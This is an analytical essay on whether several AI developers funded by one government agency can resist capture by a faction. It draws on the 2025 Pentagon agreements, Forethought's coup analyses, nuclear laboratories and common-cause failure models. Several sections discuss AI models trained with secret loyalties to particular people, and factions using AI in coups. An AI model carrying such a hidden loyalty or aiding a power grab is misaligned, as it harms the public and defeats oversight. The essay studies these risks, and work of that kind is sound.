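# Whether many AI developers funded by one government agency are truly independent

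## What a programme with many performers and one funder is

A government that wants a new technology can build it itself or pay others to build it. In a distributed programme, one agency pays several organisations at once to work towards the same goal. The agency is the funder, and the companies, laboratories and universities that do the work are the performers, a term US officials use in their award notices. The best-known American funder of this kind is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has no laboratories of its own and works almost entirely through outside performers.

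For advanced AI, this arrangement raises a question about political power as well as research management. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, comes from a handful of private companies. If a government paid for its development, whoever controlled the programme might gain a large advantage over rivals at home and abroad. Spreading the work could make the programme harder to seize, because a group would have to win over many organisations instead of one. But those organisations may not be independent if a single government pays them all, decides what they must keep secret and can send each of them the same order.

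### How such a programme runs

The agency publishes a goal and invites proposals. It usually picks several performers with different approaches, because it does not know which approach will work, and signs a separate agreement with each. Its staff then review progress at intervals. They renew the performers whose work they value, change the tasks of others and drop the rest, and they can move the money saved on one performer to another. The performers may share results, compete or never meet, so the only relationship they must all have is with the agency.

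In the United States, the agreement usually takes one of three legal forms. Under a procurement contract, the government buys goods or services for its own use and follows detailed purchasing rules. Under a grant, it supports work that serves a public purpose and normally leaves the recipient more freedom in how to do it. An "other transaction agreement" is one that is neither of these. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes the prototype version as a flexible, legally binding instrument that the Department of Defense uses to fund research and prototypes outside some of the regulations on traditional contracts. Since fewer standard rules apply, more depends on what each performer negotiates.

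Any award also has a ceiling, which is the most the government may pay, and an obligated amount, which is what it has legally committed so far. Headlines tend to give the ceiling, but a performer can count only on the obligated amount because the funder can still decide not to spend the difference.

### Proposals for centralised and distributed programmes

In a centralised project, one organisation does the frontier work, with one chain of command and one pool of computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, by 2028 at the latest. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also defended it, on the grounds that companies could not keep their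 models safe from Chinese espionage and that no chief executive should command so much power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would start with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* makes a hesitant case for a single international project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks.)

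Detailed plans for a government programme with many performers are scarcer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively favours several projects, because a single one would concentrate power, but these projects are largely companies competing in a market rather than performers funded by one agency. The closest thing to an official proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It also wanted Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" covering AI, cloud and data centre companies, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. That authority would suit a programme with many performers just as well as the single project the label suggests. Martina and Tong (2024), writing for Reuters,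 noted that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategy. As of mid-2026 the government had launched no formal AGI project, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*.

The two models are also less distinct than their names suggest. Aschenbrenner thought the government might deal with AI companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not expect it to literally nationalise them. He thought a joint venture set up through defence contracts could be "functionally a project of the national security state". Several companies would still exist on paper, but the number of companies could differ from the number of centres of control.

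### Capture by a faction

A faction is a small group inside the agency or above it, such as the agency's leadership or a circle of officials around the president. It captures the programme when it turns the money and the models to its own ends. Political scientists often use "capture" for an industry gaining control of the agency that regulates it, but here the concern is control by people in government. A faction might keep the strongest model for its private use, use models to spy on its opponents, or have a model trained with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve particular people. Forethought treats secret loyalties and privileged access to the best systems as routes to a coup in the United States, and argues that both are easier in a single project, where fewer independent experts could expose them.

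Writers who disagree about centralisation share the concern. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which favours an international halt to frontier development, lists authoritarian power grabs among the dangers of a US national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether such a project should exist, but says it should have a response plan for internal power grabs. Aschenbrenner fears the companies more than the state. He thinks it plausible that a chief executive with superintelligent AI could overthrow the government, and he trusts courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain officials. If those safeguards work, it matters much less whether performers can resist their funder, so the case for independent performers rests on the possibility that the safeguards fail.

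Capture is also hard to tell apart from ordinary politics. A new president may lawfully change a programme's goals, and performers who object are then obstructing an elected government. A faction would send its instructions through the same offices, with the same signatures. A laboratory that receives an odd but lawful-looking request may be unable to tell which of them sent it, so any power to refuse a faction is also a power to refuse a legitimate government.

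### Three kinds of independence

A performer has *organisational independence* if it has its own owners, board, staff and premises. It has *independence of decision* if it can refuse the funder and survive. A group of performers has *independence of failure* if no single cause acts on them all, so that one performer's failure does not make the others more likely to fail.

A hypothetical start-up with private shareholders, its own board and a leased building in Boston has complete organisational independence. But it and its rivals each get nine-tenths of their income from the same agency. The agency asks the start-up to remove the software that records who uses its model and for what. The board refuses, the agency lets the agreement lapse, and the start-up closes within months. Because the start-up could not refuse and survive, it lacked independence of decision. Its rivals, having watched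 this happen, comply when the same official makes the same request of them, so there was no independence of failure either.

A programme can also have some of these properties without the others. If six laboratories each depended on a different patron for funding, they would have little independence of decision, but a faction that took over one patron would gain only one laboratory.

A hypothetical programme has six laboratories, one agency and one classified network. Laboratories A and B are large companies that earn most of their income from the public. C and D are start-ups that get almost all their money from the agency, and E and F belong to universities. All six are in different cities and have separate governing bodies. The agency signs a one-year agreement with each laboratory and decides every year whether to renew it. Staff with security clearances install the finished models on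 the classified network, which the agency runs. The agency's director answers to a department head, who answers to the president, and a faction could form at any of these levels.

Suppose a faction needs all six laboratories to hand over their models without any record of use. If it has to press each one separately, and each gives way half the time regardless of what the others do, the chance that all six give way is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, about 1.6 per cent. But suppose there is also a 1 in 5 chance that the faction can threaten to cut every laboratory off from the network, and that all six give way if it does. The chance that all six give way is then 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/64), or about 21 per cent. Adding more laboratories shrinks only the second term, so the total never falls below 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the same limit applies to any shared cause: the chance that every laboratory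 gives way is at least the chance that something makes them all do so. If the faction needed only one laboratory's model, having more laboratories would give it more chances to get one.

### The Pentagon agreements of July 2025

The closest real example is a set of four agreements that the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) made in the summer of 2025. On 14 July, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, although OpenAI had received its award a month earlier.

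The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* describe the awards in almost identical words. Each company received a fixed-amount prototype other transaction agreement to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for warfighting and office functions, with the work mainly in the Washington area. The July notice lists "AIQ Phase LLC" instead of xAI, presumably because xAI signed under that name. On signing, the department obligated $1,999,998 to each company. This came to about $8 million of the combined $800 million ceiling for the four companies, so the department kept its discretion over 99 per cent of the advertised money.

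OpenAI's committed sum did not grow quickly either. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's copy of the federal record for OpenAI's agreement, shows that the obligated amount was still $2.0 million after a modification in March 2026, although the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The department may have paid OpenAI through other agreements, which this record would not cover. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, the equivalent record for Anthropic, listed the same amount in August 2025, with an end date in July 2027.

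So far this resembles the six-laboratory programme, in which one office funded several competing performers on matching terms and was free to stop paying. The main difference is what the money was for. CDAO said it aimed to speed up the department's adoption of AI and preferred commercially available products. OpenAI called its award a pilot and gave examples such as improving health care for service members' families and supporting cyber defence. Anthropic planned to build working prototypes by fine-tuning existing models (training them further) on the department's own data. Kelly's *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (2025) likewise presented Google's award as a way to accelerate the department's use of AI and cloud services. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI announced its contract along with the news that its products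 were available to purchase.

None of this paid for the frontier research itself. Investors and commercial customers paid for that, on a far larger scale. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion in a single funding round, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. That is 550 times the ceiling of its Pentagon award. If a programme did pay for the research, the funder's money would cover the salaries and computing power that keep a laboratory at the frontier, and losing it could end the laboratory's work. The four companies given awards in 2025 were in a much stronger position, and OpenAI, for example, could announce that every use under its award had to comply with its own usage policies.

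The sums were small, but at least one of the ties was close. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on classified networks through the software company Palantir when the award came. According to Goodwin (2026), the department and other national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026, when a dispute over contract terms ended the relationship. A department that has built a model into its operations also depends on the supplier, at least until it can find a replacement. The 2025 agreements can therefore show how one funder treats several performers that have other income and something it badly wants. They are weaker evidence about laboratories C and D, which would have little besides the agency's money.

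## The case that many performers still spread control

People who favour having several AI developers argue that a government would have more power over one laboratory than over six, though its power over six may still be great. They also argue that a faction inside that government would find a single laboratory easier to use. They rarely claim that each developer could defy a government.

### One project or several

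The research group Forethought made this comparison most fully in its 2024 paper on what would change if the West merged all its AGI work into one project. The paper covered racing, information security (keeping models safe from theft) and the concentration of power.

A single project would have no Western rivals, so it would have less reason to neglect safety to stay ahead. The paper suggests that this gain might be small, because regulation could also slow a race, and competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research. Merging would pool American computing power, but China might respond by speeding up too. It is equally unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but thieves would try harder to get in, and the government could protect several projects if it wanted to.

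Forethought is more confident about power. A merged project would have more resources than any of its predecessors and no competitor pushing it to sell its best models, so the rest of society would have to use weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government, because officials have limited time ("there's only one President") and can involve themselves more closely in each project when there are fewer. The designers of a single project could try to offset these effects, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But Forethought expects such arrangements to be easier to reverse than competition, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

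The paper tentatively favours several projects and lists ways it could be wrong. Several projects might be impossible to secure. Regulators might fail to restrain a race between them. Somebody might design a single project that is hard to abuse, although the authors had not seen a convincing plan. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. A reader with a higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in exchange for more caution.

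Another of their doubts matters more for a government programme. Whether the government runs one project or regulates several, a good version depends on it doing that job well. They think the difference between good and bad versions is much larger than the difference between one project and several.

The paper says the government can be heavily involved through defence contracting without merging the developers, so a programme with many performers would count as several projects.

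The argument may apply only in part to developers funded by one agency. It relies heavily on competition for customers, and laboratories C and D in the six-laboratory programme have almost no customers besides the agency, so they must please it to survive. The point about officials' limited time applies better, since a director with six agreements can give each less attention, but a funding agency also has staff whose job is to supervise performers.

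### Coups and the number of developers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the argument to seizures of power. Davidson and Hadshar also wrote the earlier comparison, so the two works are not independent support for the same view. The 2025 paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and judges the risk of a coup "significantly higher" if only one project is developing frontier AI.

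Much of the reasoning concerns AI models with secret loyalties, which outsiders would struggle to detect if one project were far ahead. The project could check its own models, but it would probably use its own AI, which might have the same hidden loyalty. Where several developers are about equally capable, one developer's models can monitor another's. If an army bought everything from a single project, all its systems could share the same hidden flaw.

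Davidson and colleagues want armed forces to buy AI from several providers, so that no single provider could stage a coup by sabotaging its own systems. They add that this fails if the providers all use AI from the same project to design their products, because that project could compromise all of those products.

Even with several projects, they still see a serious risk that company executives or senior officials could use their positions to seize power. Heads of state and military leaders might demand unrestricted access to the best models on national security grounds, and employees would find it hard to stop them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that a government has far more hard power than a company, can monitor it, and can take it over by force or threaten to. The paper treats this imbalance as reassuring because it makes a private company unlikely to end up ruling the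 world, but the same imbalance is the main problem for a performer trying to refuse a faction inside the government.

A larger number of capable developers may also help some plotters. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that as other laboratories acquire similar hacking abilities, a smaller group will be able to cause serious political disruption. The case for many performers is therefore stronger against a faction that has to control most of them than against one that needs only a single model.

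### How performers could obstruct an improper order

Suppose a faction wants all six laboratories to delete their records of who uses their models. If the laboratories were teams inside the agency, the director could reassign a manager who objected, and the team could not hire its own lawyers and sue. Separate organisations are harder to command. Laboratory A's board answers to shareholders, who may worry that an illegal arrangement will drive away customers. Its lawyers will probably want the request in writing and ask which clause of the agreement permits it. If the agency insists, the company can sue, as Anthropic did in 2026, and a judge outside the agency has to review the request.

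Davidson and colleagues think contracts are a particularly promising way to divide power. A contract could let either side veto especially dangerous work, and Davidson and colleagues argue that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But a performer has only the veto it negotiates. Laboratory A could walk away from a bad offer, but C and D would find that harder because they would be negotiating with the source of almost all their income.

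Staff also have more options. A researcher at B who objects to the order can resign and continue the same work at A, whereas leaving a single national project might mean leaving frontier research. If she reports what she saw, experts at the other laboratories can judge whether her account is technically plausible. But A may not want to hire someone who has just embarrassed the agency that funds both laboratories.

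The agency also needs the performer's knowledge. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Running it takes suitable software and hardware, and improving it takes the training code, the data and people who understand both. A laboratory that runs the model on its own servers can switch off the agency's access. In the six-laboratory programme, though, the finished models sit on the agency's network, so the agency might keep using them, or even change them, after a laboratory withdrew. Davidson and colleagues warn that any further training could produce a model that acts against its original rules. A performer's knowledge therefore gives it more control over the next model than over one it has already delivered.

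The argument from visibility is that an improper order is harder to hide when it goes to many laboratories, even if none of them could win a dispute with the agency. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about private armies, which nobody can build in secret today because the work takes many people a long time and someone would notice. Suppose ten people at each laboratory must know about the order, and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. With one laboratory, the chance that somebody exposes the order is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With six, it is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 per cent.

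These invented figures rest on assumptions that favour the argument. One is that people would recognise the order as improper, but a request to "update the logging system" might worry nobody. Another is that ten people at each laboratory are needed. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the work that now requires human cooperation, which would let a plotter involve fewer people. If only two people at each laboratory had to know, the chance of exposure across all six would fall to about 22 per cent, slightly higher than for one laboratory where ten people had to know.

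### Livermore and Los Alamos

The United States has already paid two laboratories to do much the same secret work. The funder in the early 1950s was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for developing nuclear weapons. Its weapons laboratory was Los Alamos in New Mexico. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence pressed for a second weapons laboratory. In an interview published by Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Lawrence promised him full support if he could get permission.

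The AEC resisted at first, but Teller lobbied the Department of Defense and the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy, and by late March 1952 he had so many allies that the commission gave way. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, on 2 September to "augment the efforts of Los Alamos", according to an anniversary history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022).

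*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) calls the familiar story of Teller against a complacent AEC incomplete and partisan, though not exactly wrong. Hacker, who was Livermore's own historian, gives more weight to Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley. Its physicists had successfully run an experiment during a nuclear test in May 1951, and it already had facilities at Livermore. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, both later said that this ready supply of people helped change their minds about a second laboratory.

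Los Alamos and Livermore did develop different approaches. *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes their missions as "essentially identical" but their strategies as different. It traces the difference to what the armed forces wanted, an informal rule against duplicating work, support in Congress for competition, and Livermore's position as the "second lab". Livermore's first two weapons tests failed, which delighted Los Alamos, according to Los Alamos's own account. Livermore then became known for small, powerful warheads. In 1956 Teller said that it could design a one-megaton warhead for a submarine missile within five years, less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon of that kind. Livermore went on to design the warhead for the Polaris missile.

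The laboratories also criticised each other's work. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed Los Alamos's design for the W88 warhead, judged it unsafe and advised the government not to build it. Washington Monthly reports that they were wrong, and they had a rival's motive to find fault. Still, the government heard a technical objection that Los Alamos was unlikely to raise against its own design. The magazine's larger claim, that competition between the two laboratories produced the hydrogen bomb sooner, is harder to accept because Los Alamos carried out the first successful test in 1952, the year Livermore opened.

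Neither laboratory challenged what the weapons were for or who could order their use. President Truman approved the hydrogen bomb programme on 31 January 1950, although David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, opposed the weapon. Just over a week later, the AEC approved a prototype of a giant particle accelerator that Lawrence wanted to use to make bomb material. If the head of the funding agency could not stop the programme, a laboratory that depended on the agency was unlikely to.

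The accelerator also shows that one organisation's refusal may matter little. Lawrence could not persuade the University of California to support what was essentially a production plant, so he turned to Standard Oil, which set up a subsidiary for the purpose. The AEC signed a contract with the subsidiary, and construction began that June. The university survived its refusal but did not stop the work. When the AEC itself grew cautious, however, it postponed the full-scale machine and rejected a later version outright, as Hacker recounts.

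The case is a limited test of resistance to capture. The University of California managed both laboratories, so they were less separate than six companies and universities would be. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory acknowledges that its money has come mainly from the AEC and its successors. Nobody is known to have tried to seize the country's nuclear weapons through either laboratory. The strongest check on the AEC came from Congress and the Department of Defense, which pushed it into creating a competing laboratory it had not wanted. Someone suspicious of Teller could describe the same events as a small, determined group getting its way over the agency's objections.

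### Which kinds of independence follow

Separate owners and boards give performers organisational independence, so more people can ask questions, keep records and go to court. The example of the nuclear laboratories also supports a limited independence of failure, since two groups with different methods are less likely to make the same design mistake, and each has a reason to look for the other's errors. This does not protect against political pressure, which can reach every performer at once.

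That the performers decide independently is mostly an assumption. It is reasonable for laboratory A, which could lose the agency's money and carry on, but much less so for C and D. The visibility argument requires less of the performers, since it can work even if all six would eventually comply, provided that somebody speaks out first. People outside the programme, such as judges, members of Congress and voters, must then be willing and able to act on what they hear.

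## The case that one funder turns many performers into one actor

Critics of the distributed model think the boards, lawyers and staff of six laboratories would not be separate obstacles to a faction, because it would not have to deal with them one at a time. A government can put the same pressure on every laboratory it funds, so whoever controls that pressure may get the same answer from all of them.

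### Control without ownership

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 paper by the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the US government is unlikely to take over the leading AI companies outright. A takeover would be expensive and legally difficult, and it would remove the competition that many officials credit for the country's lead. It would also probably be unnecessary, because the government could gradually increase its control while leaving the companies in private hands, a process the paper calls soft nationalization.

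They list thirteen groups of measures. Under the milder ones, the government could station officials inside each laboratory, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors at power plants. The government could also require companies to get its approval before starting a large training run or signing an important customer. It could insist on security clearances for researchers, ration computing power or appoint company directors, for which they cite the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. A "golden share" would give it a veto over a company's major decisions. Under the most extreme measure, it could become the only distributor of advanced models and choose every customer itself.

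One of their scenarios is set in late 2029, after China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. The US government responds by making the laboratories devote substantial resources to military work. It requires clearances, restricts the export of research, takes seats on the boards of the main laboratories and introduces permits for the most advanced chips. The companies remain separate, with their own names and shareholders, but this does not exempt any of them, because the rules apply to the leading laboratories as a group.

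In the discussion below the article, the authors add that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. They expect the government to want control mainly over areas such as cybersecurity and weapons, and to leave civilian uses relatively free. This may reassure a company that sells to the public, but a faction would most want the military and cyber uses.

A long list of possible measures does not prove much by itself. American banks and drug companies are also heavily regulated, and they regularly sue their regulators. The article is also a forecast, and one commenter thought it too mild. He expected that if the government became very worried about superintelligence, the legal and economic obstacles would give way, and the result would be full nationalisation or something indistinguishable from it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that the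 Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026 brought the question of government takeover to a wider public, but that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

Leaving the country would probably not free a company either. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the government could block the transfer of a company's money, equipment and model weights without asking Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that emergency powers over contracts and computing could have nearly the same effect as nationalisation, though their effectiveness without support from Congress or the courts is disputed.

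### Who would pay for a refusal

A laboratory that loses its funding for refusing an order needs money from somebody else. The economist Milton Friedman made this point more generally about political dissent in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He thought a country has a roughly fixed amount of political power, so one centre of power tends to grow at the expense of others. Wealth has no such limit, and many people can hold it independently. Private wealth can therefore check the government, but if the government also runs the economy, nobody outside it has the means to resist.

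Friedman asked how somebody could campaign for capitalism in a socialist country whose rulers sincerely wanted to allow it. Every job there is under political control, so the campaigner's living depends on the officials she criticises. The people rich enough to back her are high officials. She cannot rely on small donations, because she would have to persuade many people before she could afford to reach them. In a capitalist country she would need to convince only a few wealthy people, and there are "many independent foci of support". Friedman's essay of the same title, reprinted in 1981, gives the example of Friedrich Engels, whose business income supported Karl Marx.

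He also considered whether the socialist government could set up a fund for its own critics. The fund could not pay everyone who asked, so officials would have to choose which critics deserved support. Even a critic with money would still need paper from a state mill, time on a state printing press and a state-owned hall.

Laboratories C and D, which get almost all their money from the agency, are in much the same position as the campaigner. If C's board refuses an order, it has to find investors who can pay for frontier research and do not mind that the agency is now hostile. Those investors will ask whether C can still get chips and keep its clearances, which it needs just as the campaigner needs paper and a hall. Essential Scholars (2022) restates Friedman's argument and extends it to a government that heavily regulates private owners, since they too may have to turn a dissenter away.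 The agency could not easily solve the problem by promising to keep funding laboratories that refuse on principle, because its staff would have to decide whether C was refusing on principle or was simply behind schedule.

One of Friedman's examples is less favourable to independent funding than he suggests. From 1947, Hollywood's studios refused to employ about 150 people they suspected of communist sympathies. Friedman says the blacklist failed because it was expensive to keep good writers out of work, and he quotes a 1959 report that blacklisted writers had written at least 15 per cent of current films, often under other names. But the studios, which had separate owners and got their money from the public, still officially kept the blacklist for more than a decade. A laboratory with its own customers might behave similarly, obeying the agency in public and quietly evading it when that was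 profitable.

Friedman was describing an economy with only one employer, and the United States has many. Laboratories A and B could continue without the agency's money, so his argument applies to them mainly where the government also controls something else they need to operate.

### Why backups fail together

Engineers face a similar problem when they install backups. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million times. But if both run on the same power supply, one electrical fault stops them both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

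The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which divides each pump's failures into those that start in the pump itself and those that come from a shared cause. The Greek letter β stands for the shared fraction. *Beta Factor Model*, a page in PTC's software documentation, explains the main assumption that every unit in the group fails when the shared cause occurs. If β is 10 per cent, a shared cause stops both pumps about once in every 10,000 times they are needed, a hundred times as often as the first calculation suggested. A third pump hardly helps, because the shared cause stops it too.

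Many software engineers used to assume that the shared fraction was close to zero as long as different people wrote the programs. They based N-version programming on this assumption. In this method, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

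Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students used the same specification and had instructions not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, a different set for each student, before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

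Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the million tests. Given each program's failure rate, independent failures would have coincided in only about 126 tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding errors then gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

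Nobody had ordered the students to make mistakes. Similarly, lawyers at six laboratories might all misread an ambiguous instruction without any threat from the agency, because the same part of it confuses them all.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the experiment covered one small problem and that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and they did not claim that writing several versions was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a partial replication by Hatton also found no independence, but that Hatton later showed that several versions could still make a system more reliable. Unlike the programs, laboratories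 can see what the others do, so one that gives way may lead others to do the same, and one that refuses publicly may encourage others to keep refusing.

The question also applies to the AI models themselves, since a laboratory might rely on its model to recognise and refuse improper requests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods may be responsible. This is at most a hint that models from separate companies might misjudge the same order, because forecasting is a different task from refusing an order and OpenAI's model in the comparison was the ageing GPT-4o.

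### Orders that need every laboratory and orders that need one

The earlier calculation, in which a faction needed all six laboratories, extends to any number *n*. Let *s* be the chance that one laboratory obeys an improper order for reasons of its own, such as a timid chief executive. Let *c* be the chance that a shared cause, such as a credible threat to end all funding, makes every laboratory obey. Otherwise, assume each laboratory decides separately.

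Some orders work only if every laboratory obeys. As before, the faction's chance of success is the chance of the shared cause plus the chance that all *n* laboratories obey without it:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*ⁿ

For other orders, one obedient laboratory is enough. The faction then fails only if no shared cause acts and all *n* laboratories refuse, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)ⁿ

The table uses invented values of 0.3 for *s* and 0.1 for *c*.

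| Number of laboratories | Chance of success if all must obey | Chance of success if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

If the faction needs every laboratory to obey, the first few laboratories reduce its chance of success almost to the minimum, *c*. Going from six laboratories to twelve makes no visible difference, but halving *c* would halve the faction's chance.

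When the faction needs only one laboratory to obey, extra laboratories help it by allowing substitution, since it can get from one what another has refused. With six laboratories, each one's own chance of obeying would have to fall from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent to bring the faction's chance back down to 37 per cent.

For other orders, the faction needs some of the laboratories but not all. With the same values, its chance is 0.62 if it needs any two of the six and 0.33 if it needs any three. Six laboratories therefore offer more protection than one only if the faction needs at least three of them.

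Much of what a faction might want from AI needs only one laboratory, because software is easy to copy. The faction needs one sufficiently capable model, and enough computers to run it, to read its opponents' messages, find weaknesses in their computer networks or run a propaganda campaign. One willing developer is also enough to train a model with a secret loyalty or remove a model's refusal to do some kind of work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the obvious real test of whether another supplier will step in.

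Orders that work only if every laboratory obeys are usually orders to stop or hide something. If all six laboratories have discovered that an official's favourite model has a secret loyalty, all six must keep quiet. If the faction wants to deprive its opponents of advanced AI, every laboratory that could supply them must refuse. If it wants no record of how anyone has used the programme's models, every laboratory must delete its logs. A plot may also need one laboratory to build a disloyal model and any others that notice it to keep quiet.

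In a simple calculation, a faction's chance with six laboratories is at least as good as with one, even if any that refuse may go public, as defenders of the distributed model might object. Suppose the faction approaches the six in turn, stops when one agrees, and abandons the plan if a laboratory that refuses exposes it. If half of all refusals lead to exposure, its chance falls from 0.89 to 0.51, a large drop but still above the 0.37 for a single laboratory. If every refusal became public at once, the chance would fall to 0.37, because the faction would still have its first attempt. The calculation leaves out the possibility that rival laboratories detect the misuse later, which is one of the main benefits that Davidson and colleagues expect from having several developers.

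Similarly, Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the attacks of September 2001, that extra guards might make nuclear facilities less secure. Each new guard is another person who could help a thief from the inside. Guards may also relax because they expect their colleagues to be alert, and managers may take more risks because they feel well protected. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three mechanisms.

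Both kinds of complacency could appear in an AI programme. The lawyers at each laboratory might assume that someone at another will object, and Congress might accept weaker audits because six laboratories look like enough protection. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn sensibly replied to Sagan that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring little benefit.

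### Unknown odds and partial pressure

Nobody knows the real values of *s* and *c*. Improper orders are rare and usually secret, so there is no good record for estimating either number. Years of proper conduct by officials would also reveal little about what laboratories would do in a crisis. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argued that at very high levels of reliability no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

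Counting how often laboratories behave alike would not be enough to show that they act as one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the point that two AI models agree more often than chance would predict if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, even if nothing else connects them. Six laboratories might likewise all accept a harmless request from the agency and all reject an outrageous one. They would agree because of what the agency asked, which would not show whether a threat could make them all give way.

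The table also assumes that a single merged project would be as likely to refuse an improper order as each of the six laboratories. Forethought expects a merged project to be closer to the government, which could make it more obedient. If it obeyed about 88 per cent of improper orders, it would be no safer than the six laboratories, even where only one of them has to obey for the order to be carried out. The arithmetic alone therefore does not favour centralisation.

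Pressure is rarely all-or-nothing. A threat to cut funding may frighten some boards more than others, and a vague threat may frighten nobody. Engineers account for similar partial effects by using the alpha-factor model to estimate separately how often one event disables two units, three units and so on. Suppose the shared threat still has a 10 per cent chance of occurring, but raises each laboratory's chance of obeying to 80 per cent instead of 100. If the order needs all six laboratories, the faction's chance of success drops from about 10 per cent to less than 3 per cent. Adding laboratories reduces it further, so the 10 per cent floor exists only if no laboratory can resist the pressure.

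One laboratory that can resist the threat gives more protection against such orders than several that cannot. Suppose laboratory A ignores the threat and obeys 30 per cent of the time as before, while the other five always give in. The chance that all six obey is about 3 per cent, much the same as if all of them had some power to resist. But if the faction needs only one laboratory, A's resistance makes no difference, because the faction can go to C instead.

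## How far money gives the funder control

In those calculations, the shared threat was that the agency would cut off funding. The strength of that threat depends on how much a laboratory needs the money and whether a court would order the agency to pay anyway.

### The levers, from award to ownership

Suppose the agency wants laboratory C, which gets almost all its income from the programme, to stop recording who uses its model. Officials have some power over C before any agreement exists, because they choose who receives an award. A company that loses a procurement contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, but that office rarely reviews awards of other transaction agreements. C therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with officials long before it applies.

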